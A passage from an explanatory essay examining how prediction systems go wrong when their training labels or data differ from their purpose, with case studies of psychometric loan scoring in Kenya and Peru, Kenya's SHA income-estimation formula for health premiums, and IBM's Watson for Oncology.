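If the two groups were alike to begin with, the change in the shape of the score distribution rules out everyone having added the same number of points. Dlugosch also argues that such a change makes it unlikely that people kept their order, but that does not follow. Squaring a set of positive scores, for example, changes the shape of their distribution a great deal and leaves their order the same. The study did not test the same people in both settings, which is the only way to show directly who moved past whom.

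Even if people kept their order on every scale, a credit score that combines several scales could still reorder them. Suppose a model adds integrity and conscientiousness, each scored from 0 to 100. In a survey, one owner scores 80 on integrity and 40 on conscientiousness, for a total of 120, and another scores 50 and 60, for a total of 110. When they apply for loans, their integrity scores rise to 90 and 85, and their conscientiousness scores stay the same. The totals are now 130 and 145, so the second owner has the higher total even though their order on each scale hasn't changed.

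The applicants may have answered differently from existing clients without lying. Dlugosch points out that people with nothing at stake may skim the questions, while applicants read them carefully, and that applying for a business loan may make people feel more ambitious. On this view, neither set of answers is the "true" one. Skimming cannot fully explain the difference, though, because the existing clients' answers gave the highest Gini of the four.

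### How much the Kenyan figures can bear

Sampling error can't explain the rise in average scores, since the integrity gap is about 16 times its margin of sampling error. The four Ginis are much less certain. Each test set had about 68 people (a fifth of 342), about 33 of whom had defaulted. A standard formula for the sampling error of an AUC gives a 95% range of roughly 9% to 61% for the Gini of 35.0%, −26% to 29% for the 1.8%, and −6% to 48% for the 20.9%. If the first model worked equally well on both groups, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 35.0% and 1.8% about one time in twelve. The formula does not account for chance variation from fitting each model to only 274 people.

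The researchers kept the samples the same size because sample size affects the Gini. But they drew the 342 applicants from a larger file, and repeating the draw many times would have shown how much the results depended on which applicants were chosen.

The groups differed in their businesses as well as their incentives. The existing clients came from microfinance lenders, while the applicants came from banks that made larger loans and had a special product for traders. About 88% of the applicants worked in commerce, compared with 62% of the existing clients. A third of the existing clients had revenues below $1,000, compared with a tenth of the applicants. The researchers adjusted for revenue and sector when they compared average scores, but they do not report doing so for the Ginis. Because of these differences, a model trained on one group might predict poorly for the other even if everyone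 answered candidly.

Applicants also answered earlier, before they had a loan to repay, while existing clients answered at least six months into theirs, when some had already fallen behind. Falling behind may change how people describe themselves. If it does, the 35.0% partly measures how well answers detect past defaults, which is easier than predicting future ones.

The low-stakes sample is probably one that Klinger had already described. The larger of the two Kenyan banks in Klinger's book supplied 342 clients, 167 of them late payers, and the thesis reports the same numbers. If they are the same people, a "default" among them meant falling 30 days behind, and some of them may have caught up since. The thesis describes default as failing to pay back the loan. Part of the drop in the Gini could then come from a change in how default was defined.

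The labels are also selective, because only applicants whom a bank approved could default, and the banks used the personality test to decide whom to approve. If the score they used resembled the low-stakes model, everyone in the applicants' test set had already scored well on that model. Their scores would then have varied little, which would have made it hard for the model to rank them by risk of default.

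EFL, whose chief executive was Klinger, supplied the data and kept the exact questions and weights confidential. The finding was awkward for EFL because its early research used low-stakes data, but it also helped the company against new competitors, who would have none of the tens of thousands of applicants' answers EFL had collected by then.

A better experiment would take applicants at a single bank and tell a random half that their answers did not count. Until someone runs it, the Kenyan study gives strong evidence that incentives change answers, but weaker evidence that they ruin a model's ranking. The model built on applicants' answers did seem to predict their defaults, which is somewhat encouraging.

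### What happened when banks used the test

Dlugosch concludes that lenders should build their models on data from applicants, but admits that banks will not adopt a test until someone has validated it, and that validating it in a high-stakes setting requires banks to adopt it first. A bank can avoid this problem by giving the test to every applicant while continuing to lend to people who fail it, as long as they pass the usual checks.

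From March 2012, the fifth-largest commercial bank in Peru offered a loan to anyone who passed either EFL's test or the bank's usual screening, which relied on a credit bureau score. Arráiz, Bruhn and Stucchi (2016), in *Psychometrics as a Tool to Improve Credit Information*, followed the applicants through Peru's public credit registry. They describe their study as the first by outsiders of a psychometric credit score. The table gives the share of borrowers who fell more than 90 days behind with any formal lender in the year after the test.

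| Applicants | Passed both | Passed normal screening, failed EFL | Failed normal screening, passed EFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a credit history | 14.5% | 23.1% | 43.7% |
| Without a credit history | 20.7% | 20.0% | 16.6% |

For people with a credit history, EFL's test identified risk that the bank's normal screening had missed. Among those the screening had approved, people who failed the test were 8.6 percentage points more likely to fall far behind than people who passed. But the test could not replace the credit history. Applicants who passed it did very badly if the bureau score would have rejected them.

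EFL had designed the test for the people in the bottom row, but there is little evidence about them. Among those who passed the normal screening, failing EFL's test made no detectable difference to repayment, although the sample could reliably detect only a gap of about 14 points or more. Arráiz and colleagues also conclude that the test can identify good borrowers among people without a history whom the bureau score rejects. Only 16 applicants fell into that group, and the reported average and standard error are consistent with two late payers out of twelve people with repayment records. According to the longer 2015 version of the paper, a sample of this size could reliably detect only a difference of about 29.5 points or more.

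The Peruvian bank first used a score from a model built on data from several African countries. The model still separated better from worse risks among applicants with credit histories. This is hard to reconcile with the near-total failure in Kenya, though it is unclear how much of the African data came from real applications. EFL's researchers had found something similar in *Improving Credit Risk Analysis with Psychometrics in Peru* (2013), where a scorecard built on other countries' data had a Gini of between 20% and 40%.

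EFL soon relied less on foreign data. Arráiz and colleagues explain that its statistical model combined a pooled estimate from all countries with a local estimate, which gained weight as local data accumulated. The pooled estimate kept more weight for traits that predicted default in the same way everywhere. When EFL rescored the Peruvian applicants with an updated model, the score was better at identifying bad risks among those the bureau score had approved. But the update used the bank's own data, so the model had probably learned from some of the borrowers it was now scoring.

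In a follow-up, *Are Psychometric Tools a Viable Screening Method for Small and Medium-Size Enterprise Lending?*, Arraiz, Bruhn and colleagues (2017) studied whether the test helped people borrow. They used a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above a cutoff with those just below it. Among applicants without a credit history, passing the test raised the use of small-business loans by up to 59 percentage points without worsening repayment. Passing made no difference to borrowing among applicants with a credit history. Most of the extra loans came from other lenders. Bank staff had told the researchers in the earlier study that some applicants took their approval letters elsewhere to get money faster or on different terms, so competitors seem to have gained much of the benefit of the bank's testing.

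### Evidence from other tests

Personality questionnaires do not always predict default, even when people have no reason to misrepresent themselves. For *Measuring Personality Traits and Predicting Loan Default with Experiments and Surveys*, Karlan, Mullainathan and Robles (2011) questioned borrowers at a rural bank in the Philippines just after it had approved their loans, and told them that taking part would not affect the lending decision. General personality measures did not predict who would default. The bank was an unusual setting because 71% of its loans were not fully repaid by their due date, and the study counted all of these as defaults.

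Karlan and colleagues had more success predicting default from behaviour. Each participant was due 30 pesos for answering the survey, but the cashier deliberately handed over 50. People who left the bank and later came back to return the extra money were 15.1% less likely to default within a year. Participants didn't know the mistake was a test, so they had no reason to change their behaviour to impress the bank. A lender that used the test routinely would probably lose that advantage once borrowers learned about it.

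More recent studies of loan applicants are favourable. *Character Counts* reports Ginis of 0.28 to 0.31 for 1,113 applicants in Sub-Saharan Africa and 1,033 in Western Europe, and finds that psychometric scores improved on the banks' own scorecards. These samples are much larger than the Kenyan ones, and they consist of people applying for loans, as the people a lender scores would be. *Banking on personality*, by Fine, likewise reports that default rates fell steadily as scores rose, in several regions. But a company that sells such tests presents both papers on its website, and a vendor has little reason to publicize a trial that failed. The Peruvian studies remain the best independent evidence, and their results were mixed.

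### What became of EFL

In October 2017 EFL merged with Lenddo, a Singapore company that scored people from their phone and social media data, to form LenddoEFL. MicroCapital reported that the two had by then carried out 5 million credit evaluations, supporting $2 billion in lending by 50 institutions in 20 emerging markets. The merged company recorded how people took the test as well as what they answered. Winkle's *The LenddoEFL Assessment Part 2* describes using the information on how they took it to predict default and to check the quality of the data. Until someone tells them, applicants would find it harder to guess which pattern of behaviour a lender wants than which answer it wants.

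The company also provided its test for a World Bank-backed lending project for women entrepreneurs in Ethiopia, according to LenddoEFL's *Case study*. In 2020 the news site Tech in Asia reported that LenddoEFL could face bankruptcy over $600,000 in unpaid fees. The company appears to have closed since, although its website was still online in April 2026. The reported troubles concerned money and management, not the test's accuracy.

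## Kenya's formula for health insurance premiums

Kenya's public health insurer, the Social Health Authority (SHA), has the same difficulty as a lender whose applicants have no financial records. It replaced the National Hospital Insurance Fund in October 2024. Employers deduct 2.75% of salaried workers' gross pay and send it to SHA. Households without a salary owe 2.75% of their income, and the minimum for everyone is 300 shillings (about $2.30) a month, according to allAfrica's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026).

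Only 17% of Kenyan workers have formal jobs with payslips, according to Africa Uncensored's *Hiding Behind AI* (2026). Under the old fund, the rest could join voluntarily for a flat 500 shillings a month. Membership is now compulsory and the charge depends on income, so SHA needs to know the incomes of millions of households that have never had them recorded. It estimates them from a questionnaire about how the households live.

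### How proxy means testing works

A means test checks what a household earns or spends. A proxy means test estimates this from things that are easier to observe, such as the type of housing, the family's belongings and the number of children. Margaret Grosh, an economist at the World Bank, helped formalize the method in the 1990s for countries where few people have tax records. A statistics office first surveys a sample of households about their consumption and living conditions. Analysts then fit a regression that predicts consumption from living conditions. Households outside the sample answer only the questions about living conditions.

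SHA uses an ordinary linear regression with 43 traits:

log(spending per person) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₃x₄₃

Each x is a trait, such as whether the household owns a radio, and each b is the weight that best fits the 2021 Kenya Continuous Household Survey, which covered about 17,000 households. Rural and urban households have separate weights. Taking the logarithm keeps a few very rich households from dominating the fit. It also makes each trait multiply the estimate instead of adding to it, so a weight of 0.1 raises estimated spending by about 10.5%. Undoing the logarithm and multiplying by the number of people in the household gives the household's estimated spending, and the premium is 2.75% of that.

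Africa Uncensored illustrates the result with an invented couple who farm in Murang'a County and have two children. Their phone, radio and secondary schooling raise the formula's estimate of their income, while their iron roof and well water lower it. Their poor harvest that year has no effect because no question covers harvests. The couple earns 11,000 shillings a month, but the formula estimates 18,500, so they would owe 509 shillings a month instead of 303.

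### How reporters rebuilt the formula

SHA published the general form of the equation in March 2024 but not the traits or the data behind it. Africa Uncensored requested these, along with the exact weights, in August 2025. SHA did not reply until the Ombudsman ordered it to, and in November it disclosed everything except the weights. Africa Uncensored, The Guardian and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports published the resulting audit in May 2026. Academics at three universities reviewed it before publication, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026).

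The reporters obtained the 2021 survey and matched SHA's list of traits to its questions. They fitted one regression to a random 80% of the rural households and another to a random 80% of the urban ones, then predicted spending for the remaining 20% of each group. R², the share of variation in log spending that a formula accounts for, was 0.66 for urban households and 0.46 for rural ones. Lighthouse Reports describes these values as typical of proxy means tests elsewhere.

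The formula overestimated spending for 80% of the poorest households and was about right for 16%. It underestimated spending for more than 60% of the richest households. It ranked 39% of households in the poorest 40% above that group, and more than half of those in the poorest quarter above that quarter. Ranking households at random would have misplaced 60% of the poorest 40%, so the formula's questions do help identify poorer households, but not accurately enough to set premiums.

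The formula most often misclassified poor households as not poor when they had a trait that usually goes with money, such as electricity or a head who had finished secondary school. It also made this error more often for poor households made up mostly of women. One woman in the survey, a farmhand in Meru County, lived alone, walked four kilometres to work and ate less than she wanted. She had finished high school and had electricity, and the formula put her income at nearly twice its actual level.

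The rebuilt formula may differ from the one SHA uses, because SHA may have cleaned the data or adjusted the results in ways it did not disclose. The reporters support their version by noting that its R² values are similar to those in a working paper on the same survey by someone involved in SHA's early design. That paper is probably Ng'ang'a and Khaoya (2025), in *Social protection in Kenya*, which was withdrawn by its authors in May 2026 without a public reason. Its abstract gave a more favourable figure, with 25.9% of the poorest 40% misplaced, using a variant of regression that discards weak predictors. Because the paper was withdrawn, it cannot settle whether the rebuilt formula matches SHA's.

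### Why poor households come out too rich

Two rural families could give identical answers to all 43 questions even though one spends 4,000 shillings a month per person and the other spends 9,000. The regression would have to give both the same estimate, 6,000 shillings, which is the average of their spending on a log scale. The poorer family's premium would then be one and a half times what it should be, and the richer family's would be two thirds of what it should be. The formula pulls both estimates toward the middle, which statisticians call shrinkage toward the mean.

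R² determines how strong the pull is. Write y for a household's true log spending, ŷ for the estimate and μ for the average. A least-squares regression leaves errors, y − ŷ, that are uncorrelated with its estimates. The covariance of ŷ and y therefore equals the variance of ŷ, which is R² times the variance of y. Dividing by the variance of y gives the slope of the line that relates estimates to true values, and that slope is R² itself:

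average estimate for households at y ≈ μ + R²(y − μ)

On average, then, a household's estimated log spending is only R² times as far from the mean as its true log spending. With the rural R² of 0.46, a household two standard deviations below the mean gets an estimate 0.92 standard deviations below it, which is 1.08 standard deviations too high. If one standard deviation of log spending is 0.6, a figure chosen for illustration, the estimate is 0.65 too high in logs, or about 1.9 times true spending. The table repeats the calculation for other households.

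| True log spending | Rural estimate ÷ true spending | Urban estimate ÷ true spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 1.91 | 1.50 |
| 1 below | 1.38 | 1.23 |
| At the mean | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 above | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 2 above | 0.52 | 0.66 |

The usual checks would not reveal this bias. Households with a given estimate have average log spending about equal to that estimate, and the errors in logs average zero across the whole sample. The bias appears only when households are grouped by what they actually spend, which is how a poor family experiences it.

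Shrinkage is also separate from proxy error and population error. Both errors compare averages among people with the same recorded traits, while shrinkage comes from the differences between those people. It would remain even if SHA had perfect labels from the right population, and surveying more households with the same questions would hardly reduce it. Only questions that distinguish the family spending 4,000 from the one spending 9,000 would help.

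An overestimate doesn't raise a household's premium if the estimate stays below 10,909 shillings, the income at which the 2.75% rate produces the 300-shilling minimum. A household that earns 5,000 shillings but is estimated to earn 9,500 pays 300 either way. That is 6% of its income, and a more accurate formula would not lower it.

### Spending, income and an old survey

The law sets premiums by income, but the formula was trained on spending. Designers of proxy means tests generally prefer spending because it is steadier from month to month and people report it more accurately. It is a more defensible proxy than the hospital's use of cost for health need, since the premium is meant to reflect ability to pay, and a family's spending may show that better than its income in a bad month. But even with a perfect estimate of its spending, a household that saves a fifth of its income would pay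 2.2% of income instead of 2.75%. A household that gets by on loans or gifts would pay a premium on money it never earned, and a farming family would owe cash on maize it grew and ate. In these cases the proxy error adds to the harm from shrinkage. The audit does not measure the proxy error, because it compares estimated spending with actual spending, not with income.

The survey was also more than three years old when SHA began charging people. IDinsight, a consultancy that SHA had hired to evaluate the formula, called the data out of date because of the "multiple economic shocks" Kenyans had suffered since 2020. If smartphones had become cheaper since the survey, for example, owning one would be a weaker sign of wealth, and a formula with the old weight would overestimate the incomes of poor families who had recently bought one. Inflation would have the opposite effect, because a formula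 in 2021 shillings would underestimate incomes in 2024 unless SHA adjusted for prices. The net effect could be an overcharge or an undercharge, and the audit cannot show which because it tested the formula on held-out data from the same 2021 survey.

Another mismatch is that the survey sampled Kenyan households in general, while SHA applies the formula only to households without a salary. The reporters describe no step that removed the salaried households, and it is unclear whether SHA itself removed them before fitting its weights. If it did not, and if salaried families spend more than informal ones that give the same answers, the formula overcharges informal families. For example, if salaried families spend 30% more and make up 17% of the households with a given set of answers, the pooled average is about 5% too high for the informal ones. Where they make up half, as might happen among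 educated households in Nairobi, it is 15% too high. These errors are smaller than the ones shrinkage causes for the very poor, but they would affect informal households at every income. Anyone with the survey data could check by refitting the formula without the salaried households.

Like loan applicants filling in an honesty questionnaire, people registering with SHA have a reason to give misleading answers, which the survey's respondents did not have. Someone who leaves out a radio and a bicycle will get a lower premium than a neighbour who owns the same things and reports them. SHA told the reporters that it tries to fill in answers from government databases to avoid this.

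### IDinsight's two-step alternative

IDinsight delivered its final report at the end of September 2024, days before the launch. It found the formula "inequitable, particularly for low-income households" and "highly likely" to miscalculate their contributions unless SHA obtained new training data. It also reported that the survey had too many middle-income households and very few from the poorest areas. This is hard to reconcile with SHA's description of the data as nationally representative. If IDinsight is right, the audit's own figures for the poorest are also based on too few households.

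No new national data existed, so the consultants proposed changes to the method. They recommended replacing the single regression with a model that would sort households into low, middle and high income, followed by a separate model for each tier that would assign a narrower band. Fixed rules would then override some results. For instance, a household whose head was retired, a housewife or out of work would go into the band from 5,000 to 10,000 shillings. IDinsight estimated a 7% improvement in predictions for low-income households, but said it could not guarantee that the model would be better overall. It also advised SHA to set up a way for people to contest their premiums.

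The reporters rebuilt this version too and tested it on the 2021 survey. It placed 47% of households in the correct band, against 54% for the original regression. (These percentages seem to refer to low-income households, since the reporters also say that more than half of poor households were overcharged under the revised version.)

This comparison is weaker evidence against IDinsight than it appears, because the consultants had run their own survey and were trying to correct for changes since 2021. Such a correction should do worse on 2021 households even if it does better on current ones. If retired people had become poorer since 2021, a rule moving them to a low band would be correct now but count as an error in the audit. IDinsight's 7% and the audit's drop from 54% to 47% can therefore both be accurate. SHA cannot tell from either result how the two-step model would perform on the households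 now registering.

It is also unclear whether SHA ever used it. IDinsight gave its code to the Ministry of Health, and SHA and the telecom company Safaricom were responsible for putting it into operation. Neither answered the reporters' questions about it. A year later, SHA told the reporters that it was using the original regression.

### Choosing whom to overcharge

David Khaoya, who co-wrote the withdrawn paper, worked on the early design as a health economist for Palladium, a consultancy that advised the ministry with American aid money. Khaoya told the reporters that the designers knew the formula would misjudge both rich and poor households. They could try to classify poor households correctly and accept that many rich ones would pay too little, or try to classify rich households correctly and accept that many poor ones would pay too much. Khaoya said the government gave priority to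 assessing the rich correctly.

The reason was that a poor person with a high premium has a motive to appeal, which might get the mistake corrected, whereas a rich person with a low one "will never own up", in Khaoya's words.

The designers did face a trade-off between overcharging poorer households and undercharging others. Suppose SHA halved every estimate. In the illustrative rural figures above, a household two standard deviations below the mean would then pay about 96% of its proper premium, before the minimum applies, instead of 191%. But an average household would pay half of what it owed, and a household two standard deviations above the mean would pay about a quarter. SHA would lose half its income from informal households, apart from those already at the minimum. According to an engineer who worked on the model, the government asked whether the formula could be made to bring in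 more, so it would not have welcomed this loss.

SHA could instead spread the estimates out by dividing each one's distance from the mean by R². Households at each level of true spending would then get the right estimate on average. But individual errors would grow, because spreading the estimates magnifies the formula's mistakes as well as the real differences it captures. For rural households, the typical error would rise from 0.73 to 1.08 standard deviations, and some poor families would get far higher bills than they do now. As long as SHA uses only these 43 traits, it can only shift the errors from some households to others.

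Khaoya's argument therefore depends on whether appeals work. Applying for a review takes time, some understanding of the decision and a reason to expect a fair hearing, and the poorest households are likely to be short of all three. Florence Atieno, who lives in Huruma, a poor part of Nairobi, struggled to pay while pregnant and appealed through an automated line. SHA rejected her appeal without giving a reason. One case is weak evidence about appeals in general, and SHA's figures on how many households appeal and how many succeed would be much stronger evidence.

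An overcharged household can also simply not pay. For the period to 31 March 2026, SHA reported 4.2 million principal members from the formal sector, 12.6 million from the informal sector and 4.78 million active contributors in all, according to allAfrica. Employers deduct formal workers' contributions automatically. If all of those workers were up to date, only about 580,000 informal members were paying, or fewer than 5% of them. The share would be higher if some formal members had lapsed, but only about 21% even if half had. By August 2026, 32.2 million people were registered, including dependants, but only 5 million were paying, according to Kahenda in *SHA enrollment hits 32.2 million but only 5 million pay premiums*.

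Overcharging is only one possible cause. Few informal workers joined the old fund either, when it cost 500 shillings, and some people may doubt that hospitals will honour the cover. But a household that stops paying because its premium is too high loses its insurance and brings SHA no revenue. The designers seem to have given this outcome too little weight.

### The Authority's reply

SHA responded on 6 May 2026, two days after the audit appeared. Its main evidence was the distribution of premiums among informal-sector households. Bosire's *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions* gives the full distribution. The right-hand column of the table below shows the household income that would produce each premium band at 2.75%.

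| Monthly premium (shillings) | Share of informal households | Implied monthly income (shillings) |
|---|---|---|
| 300–500 | 45% | up to about 18,200 |
| 501–850 | 47% | about 18,200 to 30,900 |
| 1,001–3,499 | 7.1% | about 36,400 to 127,200 |
| Above 3,500 | 0.4% | above about 127,300 |

SHA points out that 92% of households owe 850 shillings or less, and says this shows the system does not force people into high payments.

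SHA's figures don't refute the audit's complaint that premiums are too high relative to what poor households have, because they include only the premiums. A premium of 700 shillings is correct for a household with 25,500 shillings a month but more than double the correct amount for one with 12,000. The figures place most households in the middle and very few at the top, a pattern that would result either from shrinkage or from there being few rich informal households. To tell which, SHA would have to measure spending in full for a sample of registered households and compare it with their premiums.

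The table also shows that about 55% of informal households owe more than the old flat rate of 500 shillings. That would be fair if they were the better-off 55%, but the audit gives reason to doubt that they all are. In a statement that Nairobi Leo quotes at length, SHA says the old fund took 500 shillings from an informal worker earning 10,000, or 5%, but only 1,700 from someone earning a million, or 0.17%. Under the new rules, the informal worker would owe 300 shillings if SHA knew their income. If the formula overestimated that income by a factor of 1.9, they would owe 523, slightly more than before. SHA can charge salaried workers more accurately because their employers know what they earn, and it says 54% of them now pay less.

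Some of the evidence on the other side is also weaker than it sounds. A community health volunteer in Nairobi told Africa Uncensored that most of the people she registers get a premium of 650 shillings, which the outlet says can be 10% or more of income for those below the poverty line. The audit's urban poverty line is 7,193 shillings a month, which must be per person because the audit compares it with spending per person. A premium of 650 shillings is therefore about 9% of income for someone living alone just under the line, but 2.3% for a family of four at the line, which is less than the legal rate.

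SHA made two further arguments. One was that proxy means testing is established practice in countries such as Colombia and Indonesia. Those countries use it to choose who receives social support, which mainly requires ranking households correctly. Shrinkage does not change the ranking, so a programme that helps the lowest-scoring fifth would choose the same people with or without it. A premium, however, depends on the estimate itself, so the method's record in choosing whom to help is a poor guide to how well it sets premiums. Even that record is mixed. Lighthouse Reports cites an Australian government study of four countries, where proxy means tests missed between 44% and 71% of poor households.

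SHA's other argument could matter more. It says it groups households into bands, charges the lowest rate in each band and "takes the lower bound estimate of each household". The rebuilt formula had no such step. If a band ran from 20,000 to 30,000 shillings, a household with an estimate of 28,000 would pay 550 shillings instead of 770. This would reduce overcharging but also undercharge more of the rich, the opposite of the priority Khaoya described. SHA may have changed course after the early design. It has not said how wide the bands are or when it introduced them, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the overcharge remains. The reporters replied that the statement neither refuted their findings nor answered the questions they had sent before publication, according to People Daily's *Africa Uncensored demands more answers from SHA After exposé* (2026).

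The poorest households are supposed to pay nothing. SHA identifies them from welfare records and the government pays their premiums, which cost 3.56 billion shillings in the financial year to March 2026, according to the parliamentary monitoring group Mzalendo (2026). That would cover about 990,000 households for a full year at the minimum premium. An earlier subsidy programme had a long-term goal of five million households but enrolled 882,291, and only 48% of those completed the biometric registration they needed, according to KEMRI-Wellcome's *Identifying the Poor for Health Insurance Subsidies* (2024). That programme relied largely on health volunteers and village elders to identify the poor, and local politicians sometimes steered places to their supporters. Asking local people therefore also leads to errors, and the audit did not test whether this or any other method would do better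 than the formula.

### Developments since the audit

The formula seems to be unchanged. In May SHA promised to refine it as more household data came in and to make appeals simpler and faster. In late November 2026 SHA was still assessing informal households by questionnaire, with the same 2.75% rate and minimum. At the end of that month the Ministry of Health published a new explanation of the insurance system, in which it defended pooling contributions and supporting vulnerable households (covered in allAfrica's *How SHA Works*, 2026).

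In July President William Ruto announced plans to abandon means testing for university funding, and Senator Boni Khalwale urged him to apply the same reasoning to health and bring back the old fund, according to allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026). Restoring the flat 500-shilling rate would end the errors in estimating income, but a household earning 10,000 shillings would again pay 5% of its income.

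## Watson for Oncology and training on invented patients

IBM trained Watson for Oncology, a program that recommends cancer treatments, largely on invented patients, and doctors at one New York hospital chose the treatment for each one. By September 2017, more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use the program, though only two American hospitals had adopted it, according to *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the medical news site STAT that Scientific American republished.

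### Where the answers came from

In 2012 IBM made a deal with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to train Watson for Oncology. A doctor enters a patient's details, and the program sorts possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". The rankings came entirely from the center's doctors. The program also displays relevant journal articles, and some customers believed that its advice came from research or from hospitals worldwide.

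The reporters watched three of the hospital's oncologists and five IBM engineers train the system on bladder cancer. For a cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, for example, the oncologists had little evidence but still had to sort the treatment options. The program therefore learned which treatments these doctors preferred, not which ones had kept patients alive. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called this "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that the hospital's experience was the next best thing to randomized trials.

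STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) draws on slides that Andrew Norden, IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, presented to colleagues in mid-2017. One or two doctors supplied the recommendations for each type of cancer. The slides list the number of training cases for eight cancers, from 106 for ovarian to 635 for lung, and call the cases "synthetic", meaning that the hospital's doctors and IBM's engineers had made them up. The earlier investigation reported a couple of dozen doctors in all, which roughly fits one or two for each of the 12 cancers that IBM planned to cover by the end of 2017. It also reported that the bladder cancer team would later add real patients' records, so the training may not have relied on invented cases alone.

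These are small numbers for such a complicated decision. Seven yes-or-no facts about a patient, such as whether the tumour has spread, make 128 combinations, which is more than the number of ovarian cases. According to the slides, IBM chose the number of cases "without statistical input". The slides also describe a recommendation of bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carries a warning that it can cause fatal bleeding. The hospital replied that it believed this had happened in system testing and not with a real patient. The slides do not mention any harm to patients. IBM said it had released 11 updates in the past year, and told Morris (2018), a writer for Fortune, that the account was not "an accurate or timely representation."

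According to the hospital, the developers started with records of past patients in 2014, but IBM decided that invented cases worked better. The hospital said that standards of care change quickly, so old records show treatments that doctors would no longer choose. It added that invented cases could cover a wider range of treatments than it had given its own patients.

These are sensible reasons. An expert can say how to treat a combination of conditions that never appears in the records, whereas a lender cannot find out how applicants it always refused would have repaid. But invented cases stay current only if doctors keep writing new ones. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, said that treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had recently changed within a week and that updating the system was a struggle.

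Replacing the fictitious patients, which critics objected to, with real records from the same hospital would not have solved the main problem. The hospital's doctors also chose the treatments in those records, so the program would have learned much the same preferences, though older ones. Training on survival would have changed the label, but records cannot show how a patient would have fared with a different treatment. The same problem arises in measuring the benefit of a loan.

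Inventing the patients created a risk of covariate shift, because the mix of cases depended on what the people who wrote them thought to include. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford researcher in medical informatics, told STAT he would want some validation that the cases were representative. The hospital said it had designed them to represent groups of its own patients, who are generally affluent.

### Agreement with doctors abroad

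IBM and its customers mostly tested the program by concordance, entering patients' details and counting how often its advice matched the local doctors' choice. Business Insider's *Here's how often IBM's Watson agrees with doctors* and Fierce Biotech reported results that IBM presented at a cancer conference in 2017. The table shows the results from Manipal Comprehensive Cancer Centre in Bengaluru, India, and Gachon University Gil Medical Centre in Incheon, South Korea. The last column gives a 95% range for sampling error, calculated from the number of cases.

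| Hospital | Cancer | Cases | Agreement | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengaluru | Lung | 112 | 96% | 91–99% |
| Bengaluru | Rectal | 124 | 93% | 87–96% |
| Bengaluru | Colon | 126 | 81% | 73–87% |
| Incheon | Colon | 340 | 73% | 68–77% |
| Incheon | Gastric | 185 | 49% | 42–56% |

At Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok, agreement averaged 83% across four types of cancer, from 76% for breast to 91% for lung. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* found about 80% agreement in a follow-up there with 590 cases.

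Chance cannot explain the low figure for gastric cancer. Norden attributed it to South Korea's treatment guidelines, which differ from Memorial Sloan Kettering's. The investigators added that South Korea and the United States each use some drugs that the other does not. Oncologists in Bangkok follow Japanese guidelines for gastric cancer.

Much of the program's disagreement with doctors can come from a single missing drug. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared the program's advice with the treatment of 235 gastric cancer patients in Qingdao, China. The advice matched the treatment in 128 cases, or 54.5%. In 55 of the 107 disagreements, the patient had received oxaliplatin with S-1, a drug common in East Asia. The program could not recommend that combination and instead offered a similar one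 with capecitabine, which is standard in the United States. Counting the two combinations as equivalent would have raised agreement to 77.9%.

The same pattern appeared in lung cancer. In *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, the program's recommendations differed from a Chinese centre's treatment for 44 of 165 patients. Of those 44, 28 had received one of two drugs approved in China but not in the United States.

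Both terms of the label specification error can contribute here. The population term is the difference between what the New York doctors would prescribe for a New Yorker and what they would prescribe for someone in Qingdao with the same tumour, knowing which drugs that person could get. The proxy term is the difference between their prescription for the Qingdao patient and the best treatment for that patient. Adding local drugs and prices to the program reduces the population term but not the proxy term, because the doctors' preferences could be mistaken anywhere, including New York.

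### Agreement as a proxy for good treatment

None of these percentages measures whether the advice was good. Emani (2022), in *Physicians' Perceptions of and Satisfaction With Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Treatment*, points out that the doctors' decisions in such studies may not reflect the evidence either. Low agreement may be harmless, for example when two drug combinations work equally well. A program that always matches the local experts may not help them, since they learn nothing new from it.

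Low agreement does sometimes reveal a fault in the program. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, reviewed 26 studies of Watson for Oncology, in which its agreement with doctors ranged from 23% to 96%. In one South Korean study, agreement on metastatic colorectal cancer fell from 64.2% to 20.3% after the country began reimbursing biologic drugs. Local doctors switched to the new drugs, but the program did not adjust to this conditional shift and still favoured older chemotherapy.

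Agreement was highest, at nearly 100%, at a hospital in Mongolia's capital that had no cancer specialists, because the doctors there were following the program's advice. Patients there might have gained more from the program than patients elsewhere, since a generalist would otherwise have treated them, but the agreement rate did not measure whether they did.

Agreement rates also depend on what counts as a match. Most studies counted a match if the program put the local doctors' choice under either "recommended" or "for consideration". Choi, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology*, studied 65 patients with advanced gastric cancer in Incheon and found 41.5% agreement when they counted only "recommended" treatments and 87.7% when they counted both categories. If a program accepts four out of six possible treatments, a doctor choosing at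 random would agree with it 67% of the time.

Researchers can also raise agreement by rechecking only the disagreements. Tian and colleagues cite a breast cancer study in which a second, blinded review of the mismatched cases raised agreement from below 80% to 93%. Some doctors may have changed their minds for good reasons, but a review limited to mismatches can hardly lower the figure. Norden said in one presentation that the design of the concordance studies "makes negative findings unlikely".

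How often the advice changed a decision is more informative. In India, a panel of specialists changed its recommendation in 136 of 1,000 cases after seeing the program's output, in 55% of those cases because of evidence about newer treatments. This shows that experts could learn something new from the program, but not that patients did better.

### Studies of survival

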